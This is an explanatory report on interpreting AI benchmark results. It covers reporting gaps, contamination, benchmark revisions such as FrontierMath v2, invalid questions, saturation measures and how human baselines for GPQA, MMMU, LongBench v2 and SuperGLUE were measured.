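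Agarwal and Jain argue that a missing score may reflect a gap in reporting instead of a gap in ability. This is right for cybersecurity and image understanding, where they found no Indian scores at all. It is less convincing for general reasoning and web research. Their tables have scores from all three groups on GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, and Sarvam-105B is far behind on all three. Its size is probably part of the reason, since it uses about 10 billion parameters at a time, while Inkling, the best smaller global model on these benchmarks, uses about 41 billion. Agarwal and Jain mistakenly describe GPQA Diamond in one place and BrowseComp in another as the only benchmark with scores from all three groups.

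Counting the benchmarks a country's developers report can also mislead. Agarwal and Jain's index of how developed testing is in each field gives coding the top mark for Indian coverage. The Indian models received that mark for short programming exercises, and none of them has a published score on the four tests of longer software projects.

Agarwal and Jain found no test that all the major developers of Indian models use, even for Indian languages. Sarvam-105B has a score on IndiVibe, which measures human preferences, and Krutrim-2 has one on BharatBench. PARAM-2's scores include MMLU Hindi and SANSKRITI, a test of Indian cultural knowledge. The name SANSKRITI also refers to two different evaluations. Because almost every model was scored on a different test, no statistical method could reliably rank the models from these results. Buyers would learn more from scores for all the models on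 one existing test, such as MILU, than from another new benchmark.

### How two models can swap places

Suppose a benchmark has 800 ordinary questions and 200 hard ones. Model A correctly answers 95% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the hard ones, while Model B correctly answers 90% and 55%. On a translated test, A and B score 94% and 86% in English, 88% and 87% in Spanish, 76% and 78% in Hindi, and 62% and 65% in Swahili.

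| What the table includes | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 84.0 | 83.0 | A |
| Only the 200 hard questions | 40.0 | 55.0 | B |
| Average of all four languages | 80.0 | 79.0 | A |
| Average without English | 75.3 | 76.7 | B |

Every number in this table is correct. If A's developer reports a score on the full benchmark and B's developer reports a score on only the hard questions, someone carelessly compiling the results will put 84% next to 55% and conclude that A is far better. But a buyer who mainly has hard questions, or whose customers speak Hindi and Swahili, should choose B.

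## When the benchmark was released, revised and saturated

A score can also be out of date. Benchmark creators correct questions and answers, newer models may have seen the questions in training, and a test that once separated the leading models may no longer do so. Four dates help readers to notice these problems:

| Date | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's release | Models trained later may have seen the questions | The 2025 AIME problems became public in February 2025 |
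| Last revision | Earlier scores may use different questions or answers | Version 2 of FrontierMath corrected 135 problems in June 2026 |
| Model's training cutoff | A model can't remember questions that appeared after its training data ends | A model with data up to December 2024 is safe to test on AIME 2025 |
| Day of the test | The harness or its limits may have changed since | FrontierMath's token limit rose tenfold in November 2025 |

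The cutoff gives no protection if the model can search the web during the test, because it may find answers published after that date.

### Contamination and fresh tests

A contaminated score partly measures memory, but in research mathematics it is unclear what counts as contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a spectrum, from reproducing a solution already in the literature to recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research.

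An evaluator can estimate how much a model gained from seeing a test in training by comparing its score on that test with its score on a similar one released after its training cutoff. Competitions provide new problems every year, and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench records when each of its problems was published. Researchers can also write new questions in the style of the old test.

A lower score on the fresh test doesn't prove contamination, because the fresh test may be harder. Scores from a second model, trained before either test came out, can show how much harder it is. Suppose this older model scores 70% on the old test and 66% on the fresh one, while the newer model scores 92% and 80%. The older model's 4-point drop must come from difficulty or chance. Subtracting it from the newer model's 12-point drop gives an estimated gain from contamination of 8 points.

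This method needs many questions. If each test has 200 questions, the standard error of the estimate is about 5.8 points, and the 8 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 per test, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the result is significant. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one year's problems can only detect a very large gain.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, publishes its problems and solutions after the systems have attempted the problems. In its third batch, in October, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems by itself and 9 with a harness called ProofCouncil. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the summer of 2026, solved none, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind on general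 benchmarks. Contamination or training aimed at familiar benchmarks could explain why Kimi K3 did worse on the fresh problems. The problems may instead have been unusually hard for smaller models, and ten problems are too few to tell.

Fresh tests also make it harder to measure progress. Astra and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, but the problems were different and may have been easier. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined the dated releases of LiveCodeBench into larger groups, on the assumption that the releases were equally difficult. This fills more cells in a table of scores, but it also hides the dates needed to check for contamination.

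Keeping the questions secret is another defense, although developers sometimes have access to "private" questions. OpenAI, for example, has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

### FrontierMath's two versions

Epoch AI has changed FrontierMath several times under the same name:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | An early set has 180 problems |
| February 2025 | The main set, Tiers 1–3, has 300 problems, including 10 public ones |
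| July 2025 | Tier 4 adds 50 harder problems, including 2 public ones |
| November 2025 | The token limit rises tenfold |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI fixes two Tier 4 problems |
| May 2026 | An AI-assisted review flags fatal errors in about a third of all problems |
| June 2026 | Version 2 corrects 135 problems and drops 12 |

Even the small changes affected comparisons. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI reran only some recent, high-performing models after raising the token limit. The two January fixes raised GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 score by two problems out of 48, or 4.2 percentage points. For one of the fixes, Epoch AI retested only models that had scored over 10%, so weaker models could not benefit from it.

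The May notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that most of the flags were probably right. After a human review, the final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, for a total of 147 of 350 problems (42%).

Epoch AI gives the error rate as 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. The first figure matches 128 faulty problems out of 300. The 19 faulty Tier 4 problems in the changelog are 38% of the tier's 50 problems but 40% of its 48 private ones, so Epoch AI may have calculated the second figure from the private problems alone.

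A model usually gets no credit for a faulty problem, even if its mathematics is right. With 43% of the problems faulty, a model that solved every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 would have scored only about 57%. Before the review, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the models had together solved 57% of the problems across all their runs, and estimated that the total would stay below 70% even with many more runs. The match between the two 57% figures may be a coincidence, but the faulty problems probably explain much of this apparent limit on the models' abilities.

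Epoch AI rescales version 1 scores for its index so that the highest possible score is 100%. It divides each score by 1 − e, where e is the error rate. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 38 / 0.57, or about 67%, and its standard error grows from 3 points to about 5.

This is only an estimate of what the model would score on version 2, for several reasons:

- The corrected problems may be easier or harder than the ones that were always sound. If Gemini 3 Pro solved 67% of the sound problems but only 50% of the corrected ones, it would score about 60% overall. If it solved 80% of the corrected ones, it would score about 72%.
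- A model can sometimes get credit for a faulty problem, for example by making the same mistake as the problem's author. If 3 of Gemini's 38 points came from such problems, its rescaled score should be 61%.
- Rescaling doesn't fix problems with the run itself. Epoch AI counted 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers as wrong because of connection errors.

Rescaling is still much better than ignoring the version. Someone who compared Gemini 3 Pro's 38% with another model's 60% on version 2 would conclude that Gemini was far behind, although its rescaled score is higher. Rerunning the old models is best, but Epoch AI initially reran only "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Backlist reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

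Large improvements are still clear despite the change of version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 of version 2 with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. Given its date, the older score probably comes from version 1, but rescaling it for version 2 would give at most 17%.

### How many questions are invalid?

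Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K, a very widely used set of grade-school word problems. The 42% figure appears to come from a misreading of the index's source.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for questions with suspicious patterns of answers. If a benchmark measures a single ability, a model's chance of answering a question correctly can be written as 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ)), where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Better models then have a higher chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. A question on which strong models do worse than weak ones may have a wrong answer key, or it may be a good question about a different skill, so experts have to check it.

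The experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The worst result was for GSM8K, where 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid. The index's chart seems to show such counts with percent signs added. It includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible as shares of 50 questions because each question is worth 2%. If the chart's numbers are counts, the results look very different:

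| Benchmark | Questions | Invalid among the 50 most suspicious | Smallest possible share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school math | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 998 | 23 | 2.3% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 4.6% |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 565 | 31 | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 4.2% |

The true rates are probably higher than those in the last column because the experts didn't check the remaining questions. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about 5% of GSM8K's questions invalid, but the version of the review's labels they used marks 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid.

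The definition of "invalid" also matters a lot, because Truong and colleagues count grading errors as well as ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When they had a language model review the first 100 questions of GSM8K and then checked them by hand, about 30 were invalid. Only about 2 of those questions were faulty in themselves. In the other 28 or so, the only problem was the grader, which in one case accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The graded answers came from the HELM leaderboard, so a tester with a better grader would avoid most of the errors.

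*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit that relied on AI alone to find faults. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems, meaning ones that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety, where grading is often more complicated.

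The auditor can also be wrong. In tests on three benchmarks with known faults, between 41% and 58% of an older Claude model's findings exactly matched a known fault, and it missed 17% to 38% of the faults. Some of the unmatched findings were real problems that nobody had listed. The 25.7% is a rough estimate and could be much too high. Still, the faults are common enough to affect results. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models.

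Epoch AI has started publishing audits called Benchmark Reviews, which may soon make it easier for readers to check a benchmark's quality. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes them as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

### Why the leaders can't be ranked near the ceiling

Three months after version 2 of FrontierMath came out, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on Tier 4, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. Even a much better model could beat Astra by only one problem, so the test is saturated for the top models.

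Saturation hides large differences in how often models fail. If one model makes half as many errors as another, their scores might be 80% and 60% on a hard test, or 98% and 96% on an easy one. With 198 questions in each test and separate runs, a gap has to be about 9 points to be statistically significant on the hard test and about 3.4 points on the easy one. The 20-point gap is well above its threshold, while the 2-point gap could be due to chance.

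Invalid questions also matter more when scores are close to the maximum. If 5% of a 1,000-question test is invalid, those 50 questions can easily change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are 10 questions apart. Truong and colleagues describe one comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K, then came second after reviewers revised the test.

### The saturation study

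Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks that people still use to evaluate language models. They call a benchmark saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

- SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)
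- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The formula uses √n instead of n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. The index is 1 if the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

The five best GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra range from 93.7% to 96.0%. With 198 questions, the saturation index is 0.93, which counts as very high. If the formula used n itself, the index would be 0.34. Akhtar and colleagues tested the same change on all their benchmarks. The benchmarks' ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The finding that about half the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends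 heavily on how the formula uses n.

The index also doesn't distinguish tests that are too easy from tests that are too hard. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other systems solved none, which gives an index of 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because better models could still spread the scores out.

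They also examined which kinds of benchmark were more saturated:

| Property | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated if under two years old, 54.5% if over five | The trend alone is not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated | The index itself depends on test size |
| Private questions | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 were private |
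| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | |
| Several languages | Less saturated | These tests were 16 months younger on average |
| Expert-written questions | Less saturated at similar ages | Age also differed between the groups |
| Known quality problems | More saturated | These tests were 21 months older on average |

If a test had four times as many questions and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.8 to 0.64 simply because the formula depends on the number of questions. Larger tests do separate models more precisely, but the study can't show that they stay useful for longer.

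The result for private questions doesn't show that keeping questions private is useless either, because it covers only four benchmarks and the index measures only how close the leading models are. If contamination raised all the leaders' scores equally, each model could look better than it is while their order stayed the same.

### How shared columns disappear

Once a test no longer separates the leading models, developers have little reason to report it. In the technical reports that Zhu and colleagues collected for 117 models, all from 2025 to April 2026, some famous older benchmarks had almost disappeared:

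| Benchmark | Models with a score | Pairs of models it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 1,830 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 1,540 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 1,081 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 45 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 6 |

These models form 6,786 possible pairs. Even on AIME 2025, both models have scores in only 27% of those pairs, and on HumanEval, an early coding test, in 0.1%. The number of comparable pairs falls much faster than the number of scored models, because both models in a pair need a score. The share of comparable pairs is even smaller across generations, because an older model may have scores only on GSM8K and HumanEval, while a newer one has scores only on tests that didn't exist when the older one came out.

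Developers also disagree about which benchmarks to use next. Baack and colleagues examined 139 releases from 2025 and found only a few benchmarks in wide use, such as GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025. Twenty-seven of the releases highlighted no benchmarks.

More of the models that Zhu and colleagues compare have scores on AIME 2025 than on any other test in the table. But its problems have been public since February 2025, so many of the newer models could have been trained on them. The 2026 competition would have been a fairer test of the newest models, but most of the older ones would have had no score on it.

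### Keeping old benchmarks or replacing them

An old benchmark is still useful for comparing new models with older ones, and for testing small or specialized models that score well below the ceiling. GSM8K, for example, can show whether a cheap model is good at simple arithmetic, though it can't rank the leading models.

Scores on a benchmark become less trustworthy as more models train on its questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect models' exposure to the projects in the test, which was one reason OpenAI stopped using it. A long series of scores on the same benchmark can therefore make progress look faster than it was.

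Replacing the benchmark gives the leading models more room to improve, but the new test may be too hard for most of them. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each system up to $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős, or $20,400 for the whole test. Four of the five systems scored 0%, so the test couldn't rank those four against each other. Human grading can add to the cost. First Proof brought 30 expert reviewers together for two days to grade ten problems.

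In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, members of Epoch AI's benchmarking team discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the creation of new tests. Faster creation would help with the shortage of hard questions, but it would also shorten the time each benchmark stays in use, leaving even fewer benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models.

The best compromise is to run both tests on the same models for a while before dropping the old one. If ten models have scores on both, a compiler can see whether the tests rank them similarly and roughly which scores correspond, then use statistical methods to link the old results to the new ones. The group should include some weaker models, because scores at the ceiling of the old test or at zero on the new one show almost nothing about how the two scales match. This has to happen before developers withdraw the older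 models, since nobody can run the new test on them afterwards.

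## Where human baselines come from and what they measure

The human score in a comparison table also comes from a test. Someone recruited people, gave them questions under certain conditions and combined their answers into a single score. The choice of people, conditions and scoring method can change that score by 10 points or more, which is often enough to decide whether a model counts as better than people.

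### What "human performance" can mean

Suppose five people take a test and score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently, so one person's wrong answer doesn't make another's more likely. A researcher could report the group's performance in at least four ways:

| Human performance | Score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 70.0% |
| Majority vote | 85.0% |
| Best person | 90.0% |
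| At least one person is right | 99.9% |

A model that scores 75% is above the average person but below both the majority vote and the score from taking the best human answer to each question. That last score can show that nearly every question is solvable by someone, but no individual performs at that level.

HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. For the human score in *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked five crowd workers to answer each question and took the majority vote, which gave 95.6%. A model's single attempt is therefore compared with the combined answer of five people. If the workers' mistakes were independent, each would only have to be right 82% of the time for the majority to reach that score. People tend to find the same questions confusing, so the average worker was probably better than that.

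Human judgments also helped decide which questions HellaSwag included. On the part based on video captions, human accuracy was at first 60%, because some of the machine-written wrong endings were too convincing. Zellers and colleagues replaced wrong endings that workers rated as realistic and kept the texts on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy then rose to 94%. This made the answer key more reliable, but the human score is high partly because the selection favored questions that people find easy.

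*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a less common definition of human performance, the 80th-percentile score on each problem. Its researchers recruited 517 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They chose the 80th percentile because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort. Combining these scores across problems can produce a baseline much higher than most individuals' overall scores. If problems were marked right or wrong and 30% of people solved each one, the average person would score 30%, but the baseline would be 100%.

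ARC-AGI-3's human baseline also includes only players who completed a level, and is the median number of actions they took. A model that needs fewer actions is therefore more efficient than a typical successful player, but the baseline doesn't show how many people failed the level.

A single score doesn't show how much people differ. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose instead reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning. In the example above, the model that scored 75% outperforms three of the five people, or 60%. This percentage is easier to interpret than a 5-point gap from the average, but calculating it requires a score for every participant.

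### Who takes the test

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This sample suits tests of everyday reasoning but would be nearly useless for graduate-level chemistry, where most participants would be guessing. Benchmarks of specialist knowledge therefore usually recruit experts.

Benchmarks differ in whom they count as experts, so a model that reaches "expert level" on several of them may have matched people with very different amounts of training. The experts for MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, were final-year college students. Those for LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, held or were studying for a bachelor's degree. GPQA's experts had PhDs or were working towards them.

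Human baselines also depend on how motivated the workers are. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that pay for the human baselines of one group of language tests ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. They suggest that low pay may explain some low human scores. Developers often pay for extra reasoning effort from their models, so comparing a model at maximum effort with a worker paid to hurry isn't very informative.

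### Time, tools and answer options

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions affect people's answers to questions about images. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and some read the question before seeing the image.

| Time with the image | When the question appeared | Human accuracy |
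|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before and after | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested on the same questions, 13 beat people who saw the image for only 80 milliseconds, but just 6 beat people who saw the question first and had unlimited time. Human scores varied by 14 points across the conditions, more than one would expect between two ordinary baselines, because few benchmark creators would show people an image so briefly. But even with unlimited time, seeing the question first raised people's scores by 5.2 points.

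The largest disagreement with a published baseline was on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images. The published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 60.6% on a test where guessing would score 50%. They viewed the images at a fixed size, no more than 6.7 inches wide, so some details may have been too small to see. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the published one covers the full benchmark in its original format. Still, a model that scores 80% on V\* would appear superhuman if compared with Kang and colleagues' participants, but would fall well short of the published human score.

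People and models also need to have the same number of answer options. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options for some of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. They recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring rule, showing people the question first and letting them take their time. For tests that depend on small details, people should be able to zoom in.

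It isn't always possible, or even desirable, to test people and models under exactly the same conditions. People, unlike models, get tired and can't read a 100,000-word document in a few seconds. A comparison of abilities should give people and models the same access to tools, but a test of whether a model could do someone's job should give people the tools and time they would have at work.

### What reports leave out

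Readers often can't check how a human baseline was measured. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced image-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from many kinds of AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a paper that Kevin Wei also co-wrote, list the main problems from such reviews:

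- Samples are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit.
- People and models answer different sets of questions.
- The human score has no margin of error.

Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. Researchers can use it to plan new studies or judge existing ones.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, a report with a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use. It should also describe any differences between the human test and the model's test. If the human score is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's score, the report should explain why. A report without a human baseline should explain the omission and offer another point of comparison.

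A comparison table has no room for all these details, but a short note can give the most important ones. For MMMU, it could read "90 final-year students, three per subject, 30 questions each, textbooks allowed, no internet."

### GPQA's four expert scores

At least four expert scores are in use for GPQA and its Diamond split:

| Expert score | Questions | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA as a whole | People with PhDs or working towards them |
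| 74% | GPQA as a whole | The same people, after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect |
| 81.2% | Diamond | GPQA's expert validators |
| Just under 70% | Diamond | People with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 |

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the scores for GPQA as a whole. It also reports that skilled non-experts reached only 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web. Stanford HAI's AI Index uses the 81.2% figure. The score of OpenAI's own experts comes from a news report that Human Progress quotes.

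OpenAI's o1 beat the experts OpenAI recruited but not the 81.2% baseline. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists o1 at 77.3% on Diamond and calls it the first model to surpass human experts there. Stanford HAI uses the 81.2% baseline and names o3, which scored 87.7% in late 2024, as the first. The choice of baseline changed the date of this milestone by only about three months because models were improving quickly. Other models continued to score between the two baselines after that, including DeepSeek R1 at 71.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 73.2% in Epoch AI's tests.

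The 81.2% figure is higher partly because GPQA used the same experts' answers to choose the Diamond questions and to calculate the human score. As a simplified example, suppose experts have an 80% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a benchmark and a 50% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts will both be right on 64% of the easier questions and 25% of the harder ones. If the new set includes only these questions, about 72% of it will come from the easier half.

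The creators removed every question that either of the original two experts missed, so those two would score 100% on this set. A new group of equally good experts would score about 72%, which is 7 points more than on the full benchmark, because the remaining questions are easier for experts. The original two would score 28 points higher than the new group because their same answers were used both to select the questions and to calculate their score.

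The actual figure is 81.2%, not 100%, so the creators must have kept some questions that an expert initially missed. They may have counted an expert as agreeing with the official answer after the expert acknowledged a mistake. Either way, the same kind of bias probably affects the figure. The experts OpenAI recruited didn't help select the questions, so their score is a better estimate of how other experts would do. But OpenAI's baseline also has weaknesses, because its announcement doesn't give the number of experts, their time limit or the tools they could use.

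The experts answered questions only in their own fields, so none of the four figures is one scientist's score on the whole test. A scientist who scored 65% in their own field and matched the non-experts' 34% in the other two would score about 44% overall, if biology, chemistry and physics each made up a third of the questions. By that standard, models surpassed individual scientists well before o1. The expert figures are still the right comparison for judging whether a model can answer a chemistry question as well as a chemist.

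An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI didn't publish the experts' scores by subject, so o1 may have scored well above the physicists but below the chemists.

Sites that copy these figures sometimes apply them to the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the score PhD experts reach on GPQA Diamond, but that figure is for GPQA as a whole. A reader who relied on it would put the human expert baseline for Diamond 16 points lower than Stanford HAI does.

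The choice of expert baseline no longer matters for the best models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, far above every expert figure, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. The choice still affects claims about small models and about when AI first reached expert level.

### MMMU's best students

In *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) reported three human scores instead of one. They recruited three college seniors in each of 30 subjects, and each student answered 30 questions in their own subject. The lowest score was 76.2%, the middle one 82.6% and the highest 88.6%.

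In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led MMMU with 88.2%, which was 0.4 points, or about four of the 900 questions, below the best human score. All 14 models in Stanford HAI's chart beat the lowest human score, and nine beat the middle one. In 2024, OpenAI called o1 "competitive with human experts" when it scored 78.2%, which is above only the lowest human score.

The 88.6% is presumably the combined score of the best student in each subject, since no one student answered all 900 questions. Choosing the best of three also tends to pick lucky scores. If all the students were equally good and had an 82.6% chance of answering each question correctly, a score on 30 questions would have a standard error of 6.9 points. The highest of three such scores would be about 5.9 points above average and the lowest 5.9 points below, giving a best score of 88.5% and a worst of 76.7%, very close to what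 Yue and colleagues found.

Luck could explain much of the spread in the students' scores, so 82.6% is a safer estimate of what a good student can do. By that measure, several models had passed the students by early 2026. The students may still have differed in ability. The three in each subject answered the same questions, and if some questions were easy for everyone and others hard for everyone, chance would separate their scores less than the calculation above assumes.

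The three levels are easily lost when one paper repeats another's scores. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of image and text benchmarks, gives human expert performance on MMMU as about 90%, which is higher than even the highest of the three. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a harder successor to MMMU, keeps three levels, but its human scores are estimates. In electronics, the middle and high estimates are both 100%, based on only nine questions.

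### LongBench v2 and the 15-minute limit

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports that human experts correctly answered 53.7% of the benchmark's 503 multiple-choice questions, which are about documents with a median length of 54,000 words. The experts could search within the documents, and after 15 minutes they could answer "I don't know", which they did for 8% of the questions. At 250 words a minute, someone can read about 3,750 words in 15 minutes, or 7% of a document of median length.

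OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, and Bai and colleagues concluded that it had surpassed people. The result shows that the model did better than people working quickly. Someone who spent a day with a document would probably do much better, but the study can't show how much.

The 4-point lead is also uncertain. If the experts had guessed at random instead of answering "I don't know", they would have gained about 2 points, halving the lead. With 503 questions, random error alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 6 points, if the two results are treated as separate runs.

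The experts' answers also influenced which questions stayed in the benchmark. When a reviewer answered a question correctly within three minutes, the writer had to make it harder. This lowered the human score by removing some of the questions people found easiest, whereas the selection of GPQA Diamond raised it. Bai and colleagues also sent back questions that three small or fast models all answered correctly, so the filter put some models at a disadvantage too.

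The scores by difficulty are even more misleading. People scored 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones, while o1-preview scored 66.8% and 52.1%. But Bai and colleagues classified a question as hard only if the reviewer failed to solve it within ten minutes and at least two of the three models also got it wrong. This sorting raised the human score on the easy set and lowered it on the hard set, so the scores can't show whether people are better than the model at easy questions and worse at hard ones.

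Even the original paper gives two different overall human scores, 53.7% in its abstract and results and 50.1% in its conclusion. The 50.1% figure is the score of the best model that answered without extended reasoning. Anyone copying a human baseline should check it against the results table.

### Earlier claims of superhuman language skills

Researchers were already debating these problems before chatbots became popular. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, noted that some systems had approached or exceeded human scores on tests of drawing conclusions from text. But the tests contained statistical patterns that could reveal the answers, so it was unclear how much real progress the scores represented.

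SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests from 2019, soon had the same problem. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* lists Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3 and the human baseline at 89.8, and cautions that this average doesn't mean AI had surpassed people on every task. Declerck and colleagues later compared the best systems with people task by task:

| SuperGLUE task | Human score | Best system | System's lead |
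|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | 81.8 | 89.6 | +7.8 |
| ReCoRD (reading news) | 91.7 | 96.4 | +4.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 89.0 | 92.4 | +3.4 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 93.6 | 96.0 | +2.4 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 80.0 | 77.7 | −2.3 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100.0 | 99.4 | −0.6 |

The systems' largest lead was on MultiRC, where people had a fairly low score. They could not pass people on COPA, where people had a perfect score. A low human score leaves more room for a model to score higher but doesn't guarantee that it will, as the WiC results show. A low human score may mean that the task is hard for people, that the participants were careless, or that some of the official answers are wrong.

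Declerck and colleagues found signs of the last two problems. The ReCoRD workers earned $3.60 an hour, and the pay for MultiRC is unknown. In one BoolQ example, a passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true", so a careful reader would be marked wrong. A system trained on similar questions may learn patterns that lead to the official answer even when the text doesn't support it.

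On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task, systems answered the full test set, while people answered 100 questions, or about 3% of it. A human score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the systems' lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance. The human score for WiC, another SuperGLUE task, is an average of individual scores, while most of the others come from majority votes, so an overall human average for SuperGLUE mixes individual and group performance.

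These criticisms show that half a point on the SuperGLUE average was far too small a difference to support a claim about human ability in general. They don't show that people were better than the systems, since some of the flaws lowered the human score and others, such as voting, raised it.

### Scales based on the whole human population

Romero and colleagues propose placing questions and AI systems on scales that show how rare an ability is in the world's population. This is more ambitious than improving the baselines for individual benchmarks. A result would have the same meaning on every benchmark, even one that no person has taken.

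A question's level on such a scale is L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Each of 18 abilities and areas of knowledge has its own scale.

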